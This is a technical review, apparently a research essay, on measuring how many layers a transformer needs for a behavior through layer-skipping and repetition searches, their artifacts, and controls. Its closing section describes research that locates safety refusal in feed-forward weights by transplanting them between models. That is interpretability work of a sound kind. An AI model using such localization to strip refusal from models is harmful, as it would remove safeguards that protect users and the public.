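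In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) tested whether repeating layers is worth the extra computation. They used held-out text to choose a block of layers in Qwen3 8B and ran it twice, so that each token passed through 45 layers instead of 36. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, but neither gain was statistically significant.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with and without a repeated block, on the same data and for the same number of steps. Only the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, clearly benefited, scoring 48.3% with the repetition and 44.2% without it. Part of this gain came from finishing answers that would otherwise have run out of tokens. Forcing the model to answer before the limit raised the score without repetition to 54%. When both versions had this rule, the repeated block still scored 57.3%, compared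 with 54.8% for the best alternative using the same compute. A gain from repeating layers can therefore come partly from finishing more answers, and an experimenter has to rule this out before concluding that a question needed more depth.

### How the search works

There are already too many layer subsets to test them all, and allowing layers to repeat makes the number of possible programs far larger. Li and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its tries near options that have looked promising so far. For each question, the search repeats four steps.

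1. Start from the standard order and follow the most promising edits so far.
2. Add a new edit, which skips or repeats a block of up to four layers.
3. Run the model with the resulting program, and give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Add the reward to the record of this program and of the programs that led to it.

A program's score determines how promising it is:

score = R/v + c · √(ln V / v) − λ · (program length / L)

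Here v is the number of times the search has visited the program, R is the total reward from those visits, V is the number of runs so far, and L is the number of layers in the model. The first term favors programs that have led to right answers, the second favors programs the search has rarely visited, and the third penalizes length. An earlier version of the study, *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025), set λ to 5 and ran 200 tries per question.

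With λ at 5, length strongly affects a program's score. Suppose that after 20 runs on a 36-layer model, program A has 36 layers and one success in three visits, while program B has 32 layers and no success in two visits. With c = √2, a common choice, A scores −3.25 and B scores −2.71, so the search continues from B. The first two terms have nearly the same sum for both programs, so the length penalty determines which scores higher. The search therefore tries short programs more often, which makes short valid programs easier to find than long ones.

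### What the searches found

Li and colleagues searched for programs on DART-Math, a set of math problems in five levels of difficulty. The prompt told the models to give only the final answer, so they could write out little of their working. A model had a shorter valid program for 71.9% of the questions it answered correctly in the standard order. For 34.0% of the questions it got wrong, a shorter program corrected the answer.

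The table shows the percentage of questions solved at the easiest and hardest levels. In the last three columns, a question counts as solved if the search found any valid program of that type.

| Model | Level | Standard order | Skips only | Repeats only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 37.7 | 45.3 | 55.0 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 25.8 | 30.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen1.5 MoE | 1 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 57.3 | 74.7 |
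| Qwen1.5 MoE | 5 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 19.5 | 31.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1 | 26.9 | 47.6 | 60.9 | 87.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 5 | 1.3 | 11.6 | 16.9 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 | 42.3 | 67.1 | 70.3 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 8.6 | 18.7 | 22.5 | 44.2 |

These numbers measure how often at least one of the programs the search tried gave the right answer. Someone who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which program to use.

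A shorter program may also be only one layer shorter, and deleting a single middle layer often leaves a model's answer unchanged. In the 2025 version, even the shortest 5% of valid programs for the 32-layer Llama 3 8B models averaged about 22.5 to 25 layers. The search also limits how short a program can be. Li and colleagues' released code searches only programs of 24 to 44 layers for Qwen3 8B, so it would miss a valid program with 20 layers.

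In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with their own version of the search. They added Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B to the original four models and used a new set of questions that mixed competition problems with GSM8K. Combining skips and repeats again solved the most questions. On five of the six models, 50.5 to 91% of the solved questions at each level had a valid program shorter than the standard order. On the sixth, Qwen1.5 MoE, the share was 39 to 45%.

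They also found that harder questions needed repeats more often on five of the six models. A question that the standard order solves can't need a repeat, and the standard order solves fewer of the hard questions. In Qwen3 8B, it solved 48.6% at the easiest level and 11.2% at the hardest. This gap may explain why the finding seems to conflict with the flat results from studies that measured difficulty by skipping layers.

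Leaving out the questions that the standard order solves removes most of the trend. In Qwen3 8B, among the remaining questions that the search solved, the share with no valid program without repeated layers was about 55% at the easiest level and 61% at the hardest. The same calculation from the published accuracies shows a change of about seven percentage points or less in five of the models and a clear rise only in Qwen3 32B, from 36% to 50%. Qwen3 32B often started to reason in writing and hit the 50-token limit before answering, which happened on 75% of the hardest test questions. Some of its repeats may therefore have helped only by making it answer sooner.

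### Finding a right answer by trying many programs

A search that tries many programs can find a right answer by chance, and such a success doesn't show how many layers the question needs. Suppose the standard order gets a question wrong, and 100 other programs each have an independent 2% chance of getting it right. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. If half of these programs are shorter than the standard order, the probability that at least one shorter program succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. Li and colleagues corrected 34.0% of wrong answers with shorter programs, and about 21 shorter programs with the same 2% chance would be enough to match that rate.

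Real programs aren't independent, because many small edits lead to the same answer. If the 100 programs fell into ten groups that each produced a single answer, the chance of success would drop from 87% to 18%. The calculation therefore shows only how large the effect of luck could be.

Luck is a bigger problem for multiple-choice questions. With four options, 20 independent guesses would include the right answer 99.7% of the time. In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues ran the search on six models, using the easier set of ARC science questions. With their layers in the standard order, the models scored between 24.8%, about the level of guessing, and 76.0%. After the search, all six scored 95.8%. If the search mainly uncovered knowledge the models already had, the stronger models should have kept some of their lead.

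Westerhoff and colleagues ran a control that limits this kind of selection. They picked the programs that solved the most training and validation questions, then ran those same programs on new questions. On average, at least one of the best five programs was correct on 43% of the new questions. Five answers sampled at random from the unaltered model included a correct one on 37%.

The altered models therefore produced more useful variety than ordinary sampling did, but the advantage was only six percentage points. A list of 100 programs solved 71% of the new questions, compared with 28% for the standard order. Since the standard order had only one try, that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of changing layers from the benefit of trying 100 times. Both controls also require the answer key to identify which program was right.

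The program that a search finds can depend more on chance than on the question. Li and colleagues' released code starts every question's search from the same random seed, so the searches begin with the same edits. When Westerhoff and colleagues ran this search on Qwen3 8B with the easiest questions, the most common valid program appeared for 60.7% of questions. When they used a different seed for each question, the most common one appeared for only 0.9%, although accuracy barely changed. The shared seed therefore largely explains why one program looked like the model's usual shortcut.

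### How easily a correction breaks

If a program works because it contains the layers that a question needs, restoring a skipped layer should usually leave the answer correct. Westerhoff and colleagues tested this on programs that corrected a wrong answer with at least two edits. They undid one edit at a time, restoring a skipped block or running a repeated one only once, and checked whether the answer was still correct. Undoing an edit made the answer wrong again in 45 to 67% of cases, depending on the model. In most models, the difficulty of the question had little effect on this rate.

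Layers don't contribute independently, so a needed set of layers could also fail when another layer is restored. But the corrections often depended on the skipped layers being absent, which makes it hard to treat those layers as merely unnecessary. Still, 33 to 55% of the corrections survived the change, far more than if each program had an independent 2% chance of being right. Similar programs tend to give similar answers, so the corrections aren't pure luck.

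Westerhoff and colleagues had a language model judge whether each wrong answer was related to the right one, for example by being close in value or having the wrong sign. The search corrected 63.7% of the related answers and 40.6% of the unrelated ones. They suggest that programs mostly make small adjustments to answers the model has nearly reached. For instance, a program that turns 142 into 126 might only slightly change the scores of a few digits.

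### Gains from answer format

The search requires knowing the right answer, so Li and colleagues also trained a small router network to choose a program from the question alone. On the easiest level, Llama 3.2 3B answered 54.6% of new questions correctly using the router's first choice, compared with 48.9% when it sampled one answer with its layers in the standard order. A router that reliably picked shorter programs for new questions would be much better evidence about depth than a search.

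Westerhoff and colleagues traced the gains they could reproduce to answer format. The original prompt told models to put the answer in a box, with "ANSWER" as a placeholder. On their own questions, Qwen3 8B copied this placeholder 43.8% of the time instead of answering, and Qwen 2.5 3B usually wrote reasoning until it ran out of tokens. With the original search and prompt, the router improved accuracy only on these two models, and only on questions where the standard layer order had failed to give a usable answer. Applying a single program, chosen on validation questions, to every test question improved accuracy more than the router did.

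Adding one worked example, "What is 1+1?", to the prompt fixed most of these failures. With the layers in their standard order, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on the easiest competition problems rose from 0.9% to 54.2%. With this prompt, neither the router nor the single program improved accuracy on any of the four models. Westerhoff and colleagues couldn't explain all of the gains that Li and colleagues had reported, because these included gains for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen1.5 MoE, which didn't have these format problems.

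Format also explains an apparent success in Qwen3 32B. On the hardest questions, a single program raised accuracy from 5.6% to about 13% by making the model answer before the 50-token limit. With its standard layer order, the model reached 37.0% when it had 1,024 tokens to write its answer.

### Gains from answer position

Westerhoff and colleagues ran a separate search with Qwen3 8B for each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question. For 6,866 questions that the standard layer order got wrong, the search found at least one program that corrected the answer. They then shuffled the options and tested each of these questions with its own shortest correcting program. The programs' accuracy fell from 94.2% to 17.7%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. The standard layer order's accuracy on the whole benchmark fell only from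 42.2% to 41.9%.

The comparison is slightly biased against the programs, because the search had selected them for the original arrangement of the answer choices. A better comparison uses questions that the standard order of layers had answered correctly. After shuffling, the standard order still answered about 70% of these correctly, while the accuracy of the alternative programs for such questions fell from 96.8% to 36.6%. This matters for estimates of depth because an alternative program for an already solved question seems to show that the model had more layers than it needed, but in many cases the altered model no longer chose the right answer once that answer had moved.

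Some programs biased the model toward one answer letter. Skipping layers 20 to 23 made Qwen3 8B answer C on 76% of questions, and skipping layers 28 to 31 made it answer A on 74%. With 32 layers instead of 36, the first program is a shorter valid program for many questions whose answer is C. But it was right on only 13.1% of test questions, compared with 43.9% for the standard order.

A router trained on MMLU-Pro proposed the same five programs, including these, for every question. At least one of the five was right on 62.5% of new questions. Westerhoff and colleagues got 62.8% by combining the standard order's answer with the four fixed guesses A, B, C and D. The fixed guesses were therefore as useful as four altered models.

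### What a shortest valid program bounds

If the shortest valid program found for a question has 28 layers, then an altered version of the network answers that prompt correctly after running 28 layers, and the experimenter found it by checking outputs against the correct answer. This gives an upper bound on the depth needed to output that answer after that prompt. It doesn't alone bound the depth needed to add two numbers or recall a fact, because an altered network that always outputs "C" also passes the test when the answer is C. It isn't a lower bound either, because an incomplete search may have missed a shorter program.

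Repeated layers make the layer count harder to interpret. A program that uses 20 different layers and runs eight of them twice has 28 serial layer steps but only 20 sets of weights. An experimenter should report both counts, using 20 to estimate how many layers must remain in the model and 28 to estimate how long the computation takes.

Paraphrasing the question would be a simple check. If each program had an independent 2% chance of answering each version correctly, the probability that at least one of 100 programs would answer the original question and three paraphrases correctly would be only about 0.0016%. But paraphrases have the same answer, so a program that always produces that answer would pass. The test should also include versions with a different answer, such as the same word problem with new numbers or the same options in a new order.

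The experimenter could also run the same search for a chosen wrong answer, such as 52 for 7 × 8. If the search found short programs for wrong answers about as often as for right ones, its success on the right answers would be weak evidence about what the model can compute. For a fair comparison, the wrong answers should be about as likely as the right ones in the unaltered model. The experimenter could also run the layers in their standard order and sample as many answers as the search tries programs, to measure how much of the search's success comes from having many tries.

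The strongest control is to fix the program before testing it. An experimenter could choose one program using a set of two-digit additions, then run it unchanged on new additions. If a 28-layer program without repeats matched the full model on the new additions, 28 layers would be an upper bound on the depth needed for that kind of addition in that prompt format. Restoring skipped layers one at a time would then show whether the answers depend on the layers that remain or on the absence of the others.

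## Separating the depth of one behavior from the depth every behavior shares

Suppose an experimenter finds that 20 layers of a 32-layer model add new pairs of numbers as well as the full model does. Addition then needs at most 20 layers in this model. But some of those layers process the prompt or produce the answer, which every behavior requires, so the result doesn't show how many of the 20 are specific to addition.

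Ruling out every smaller set is impractical in a model with 32 layers, but a complete search is realistic in a small one. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, which form 4,096 subsets, so running 1,000 short prompts through all of them takes about four million passes. This search would give the exact needed depth for one set of prompts, one pass mark and one way of replacing layers.

### Designing a fair comparison

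The behavior should be a single-token answer, so that errors can't build up across tokens and the model can't make up for missing layers by writing out steps. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any Boolean circuit of size T if it first writes T intermediate tokens. Curth and colleagues used family-relation stories with single-token answers, but they didn't delete layers in their experiments.

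The experimenter also needs a control task with the same kind of prompt and answer but without the computation being studied. For addition, the test question might be "What is the sum of 3 and 4?" and the control question "What is the first of 3 and 4?" Both contain two numbers and have a one-digit answer, so reading the prompt and producing the answer should take about the same number of layers.

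Even when two tasks share a format, comparing them can mislead if the model is much more confident on one. Suppose that in the intact model the right digit leads the runner-up by 6 logits on the control but by only 1 on addition. If removing a layer shrinks both leads by 2 logits, the model gets addition wrong and the control right, even though the layer contributes no more to addition than to the control. The experimenter can reduce this problem by choosing questions with similar leads, or by recording the leads as well as the answers. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) prunes a model that reasons in vectors instead of words, and measures both how often the pruned model makes the same choice as the full one and how closely the two models' leads agree.

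Addition and the control task should get the same search with the same number of tries, because extra tries for addition alone could lower only its layer count. Adding up the effects of single deletions can't replace the search. In *AutoPruner* (2026), a study of models that control robots, removing two layers together changed the robot's actions by less than the sum of the two separate changes for 94 to 99% of the pairs tested. In the same study, one model failed without a certain set of eight layers but worked after further training. If the experimenter allows such training, called healing, both tasks should therefore get the same amount, on text that favors neither.

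The result should also hold for more than one replacement, since the choice of replacement can change which layers look necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reports that patching and ablating the same site can lead to different conclusions, even in small transformers trained only to look up values for keys. If the replacement is an average output, the experimenter should calculate it from addition and control prompts together, so that the average doesn't reveal the task.

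Finally, the experimenter should keep the set of layers fixed and test it on new questions with different answers, to rule out artifacts like the answer-position effect that Westerhoff and colleagues found.

### Why a difference of two layers isn't the behavior's own depth

In a hypothetical 32-layer model, addition survives with 20 layers and the control survives with 18. Both results hold on new questions and with several replacements. The difference suggests that addition itself takes two layers.

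That would be correct if the addition set contained all 18 control layers plus two more, but the two sets can overlap in many other ways and still differ in size by two.

| Layers in both sets | Only in the addition set | Only in the control set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 14 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The subtraction gives the number of layers found only in the addition set minus the number found only in the control set. Picking the first number also takes some computation, which the subtraction removes from the estimate for addition.

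A more useful comparison is the smallest set of layers that passes both tests. Suppose this set has 23 layers, five more than the control needs alone and three more than addition needs alone. The original difference of two is five minus three. If the searches are complete, neither increase can be negative, because any set that passes both tests also passes each one separately. If the searches are incomplete, all three counts could be too high. A better search might find a 17-layer set that passes the addition test while the control's count stays at 18, which would make the original difference −1.

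The number of extra layers that addition needs still depends on the control. With an easier control, such as repeating a single digit, it might be seven instead of five. The count also leaves out layers that contribute to the addition but are needed for the control too. If layer 12 both finds the two numbers and begins to add them, the control needs it to find the numbers, so it isn't counted.

Redundant layers cause a different error. If any two of layers 14 to 17 can do the addition, the smallest set includes only two of them, even if all four contribute in the intact model.

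The extra layers may also work in parallel. For example, one could determine whether the sum is odd or even while another determines its approximate size, so the two layers would add only one sequential step.

A complete search would support a statement such as "on these prompts, with this pass mark and these replacements, keeping addition takes five more layers than keeping the control alone". The experimenter could also look for layers that matter to only one task. If removing layer 15 from the 23-layer set reduces addition to guessing under every replacement but leaves the control intact, then addition depends on layer 15 in that set. This is good evidence that the layer matters specifically to addition, but it doesn't show how many extra layers addition needs.

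### One layer can hold several steps

Even an exact layer count doesn't give the number of sequential steps a behavior needs. A layer can usually perform at least two, because its feed-forward part reads what its attention part has just added. In designs that run both parts in parallel, the feed-forward part can't use that information until the next layer, so the same steps may take more layers.

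Two small programs show how the counts can differ. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", and another sorts a list of distinct numbers.

| Program | Attention, layer 1 | Feed-forward, layer 1 | Attention, layer 2 | Feed-forward, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
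| Share of "x" | Idle | Marks each "x" | Averages the marks | Idle |
| Sorting | Begins to count the smaller numbers | Finishes the count | Moves each number into place | Idle |

Each program breaks if either of its layers is deleted, so both have a needed depth of two. But calculating the share takes two sequential steps, and sorting takes three. If the feed-forward part ran before attention in each layer, the share program would fit in a single layer. Lindner and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by counting attention and feed-forward parts as separate layers.

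A layer can also advance many parts of a problem at once. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, studied chains of facts such as 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4. The model gets the facts and a starting number, and has to output the number reached after a fixed number of steps. Their rules allow a token to collect information from an earlier token if the two are neighbors in a fact or already hold a number in common. With the facts in order and 1 as the starting number, three layers are enough for three steps.

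1. In the first layer, the second number of each fact collects the first, which gives {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}.
2. In the second layer, the last of these collects from {2,3} and now holds {2,3,4}. The starting token collects from {1,2}.
3. In the third layer, the starting token, which now holds {1,2}, collects from {2,3,4} and reaches 4.

The maximum number of steps grows quickly with the number of layers, because each layer joins pieces that the previous layer has already joined. With L layers, the maximum is between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2, depending on the order of the facts. For five layers, that is between 15 and 40.

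The order of the facts in the prompt affects how many layers are needed, because a token can only collect information from earlier tokens. In a chain of four facts, the third can collect from both of its neighbors at once if it comes after them in the prompt. Three layers are then enough for all four steps, while other orders would need a fourth. When Tian and colleagues trained a three-layer model on four-step problems, it got about 90% right with the favorable orders and about 20% with the others. It solved three-step problems perfectly.

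The limits assume that a model reasons only by this kind of matching and copying, and a large language model might have other shortcuts. But the experiment shows that the order of the facts alone can change how much depth a question needs. The prompts for a behavior and its control should therefore give their facts in the same orders, and an experimenter should report the results for each order separately before averaging them.

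### Checking the method on tasks of known depth

The best way to learn how reliable a deletion estimate is would be to test it on a task whose required depth is already known. Theorists have studied several tasks that might be suitable.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, analyzed a task called k-hop induction. For one hop, the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token and reports the token that followed it. Each additional hop repeats the search from the position of that reported token. In the string "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to "b" after one hop and to "c" after two. They proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, so 16 hops need at most six layers.

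The proof that depth must grow with the logarithm of k is weaker because it applies only to models of limited width and depends on an unproved conjecture about how quickly many computers working together can tell one large ring of connections from two smaller ones. It also describes growth for large k, so it doesn't give an exact minimum for 16 hops.

Training experiments support the formula. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on a mixture of tasks with up to 16 hops. Four-layer models worked well up to four hops, five-layer models up to eight, and six-layer models up to 16. Under the formula, five layers could handle up to 15 hops, so the trained five-layer models may not have used all their depth.

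Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, considered regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize by reading one symbol at a time. They proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n symbols, so 32 layers are enough for 64. They also trained models with 6 to 24 layers to follow a series of rearrangements of five objects and report the combined result after each one. For each depth, they took the best of several training runs and found the longest series that the model handled with at least 95% accuracy. The results fit the line

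depth = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

so each doubling of the length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the proof.

The totals differ more than the slopes. On the line, 24 layers are enough for a series of about 310 rearrangements, whereas the construction in the proof would use 41. Part of the reason may be that the construction has to work for every regular language and make no errors. Its depth is sufficient for the task, but trained models can do the task with fewer layers.

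Even an exact minimum depth for a task could only show that a deletion estimate is too low. Deleting layers from a transformer leaves a shallower transformer, so the minimum still applies. If the estimate fell below the proven minimum, something would have to be wrong with the test, such as questions that a model can answer by a shortcut. An estimate above the minimum could still be right, because a particular set of weights may need more layers than the task does.

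Trained models probably spread simple algorithms over more layers than necessary. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compared transformers of several depths, all trained on the same artificial data, with a known algorithm for the task. The deeper models showed the same progression stretched over more layers, although a model still needed a certain minimum depth to predict well. The study measured how similar layers were but didn't delete any, so it doesn't show whether the deeper models could have worked with fewer.

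Training shallow models from scratch would allow a direct test. If a six-layer model learns to follow 16 hops and repeated attempts with five layers fail, a deletion search on the six-layer model should show that it needs all six. The experimenter could then train a 12-layer model on the same task and repeat the search. An estimate of six would match the shallowest model that had learned the task, while an estimate of 11 would suggest that the deeper model had learned a method that depends on most of its layers. The failures at five layers wouldn't prove that the task requires six, because training can miss a solution that exists.

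Compiled models can test whether the search overestimates or underestimates depth, because the experimenter knows what every layer does. They could compile a program into two working layers, add six idle ones and check whether the search returns two. A harder test could include duplicate layers, or a behavior and a control that share their first steps. The compiler sometimes uses more layers than a program requires, so the experimenter would first have to verify the minimum by hand.

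A method could pass these tests and still fail on a language model. Tracr's models have no normalization and keep each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so deleting a layer disturbs them much less than it would disturb a trained network. Lindner and colleagues made two compiled models somewhat more realistic by training a projection that compresses the variables into a smaller space, where they can interfere with one another.

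Searches of preprints since mid-2025 found no study that checks a layer-deletion estimate against a known required depth. The closest work found was *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, which prunes a model on problems with a known number of hops. It removes attention heads and feed-forward parts from a block that the model runs five times, and each removal applies to all five runs. The result can show which parts of the block matter, but not how many runs a problem needs.

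### Where refusal is stored

In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari investigated which weights make a model refuse harmful requests. They used two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same design, but only one reliably refused harmful requests. The researchers copied selected weights from that model into the other and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused.

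Copying the feed-forward weights transferred much more of the refusal than copying the attention weights, and the strongest contributions came from the middle of the network. Some hybrids with only part of the feed-forward weights refused more harmful requests than those with all of them. Most tests used at most 30 requests, which Zong and colleagues selected because one model refused them and the other complied. The main findings held for one pair of models in a test with 100 requests selected in the same way.

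These results don't show how many layers refusal needs, because every hybrid still runs all its layers, including those with weights from the model that complied. Zong and colleagues say that their experiments show where the relevant information is stored rather than how the model computes a refusal.

Suppose two 32-layer models are identical except for one layer in the middle, and only one of them refuses. Copying that layer into the other model transfers the refusal completely, but the model might still need ten earlier layers to understand the request and ten later ones to produce the response, for a needed depth of 21. Conversely, safety training might change all 32 layers slightly, even if far fewer would be enough for the model to refuse.

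To estimate the depth refusal needs, an experimenter would have to remove layers from the model that refuses and check whether it still rejects harmful requests. Harmless requests with similar wording would be a natural control, because a damaged model that refuses everything would otherwise pass. Zong and colleagues included such requests in their transplant tests. In one pair of models, copying all the feed-forward weights made the hybrid refuse about a third of the harmless requests they had selected.

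Refusal would be harder to score on a single token than addition, because a model can begin a refusal in many ways, and the same polite opening can lead to either a refusal or an answer. Zong and colleagues read every response themselves to decide whether the model had refused.
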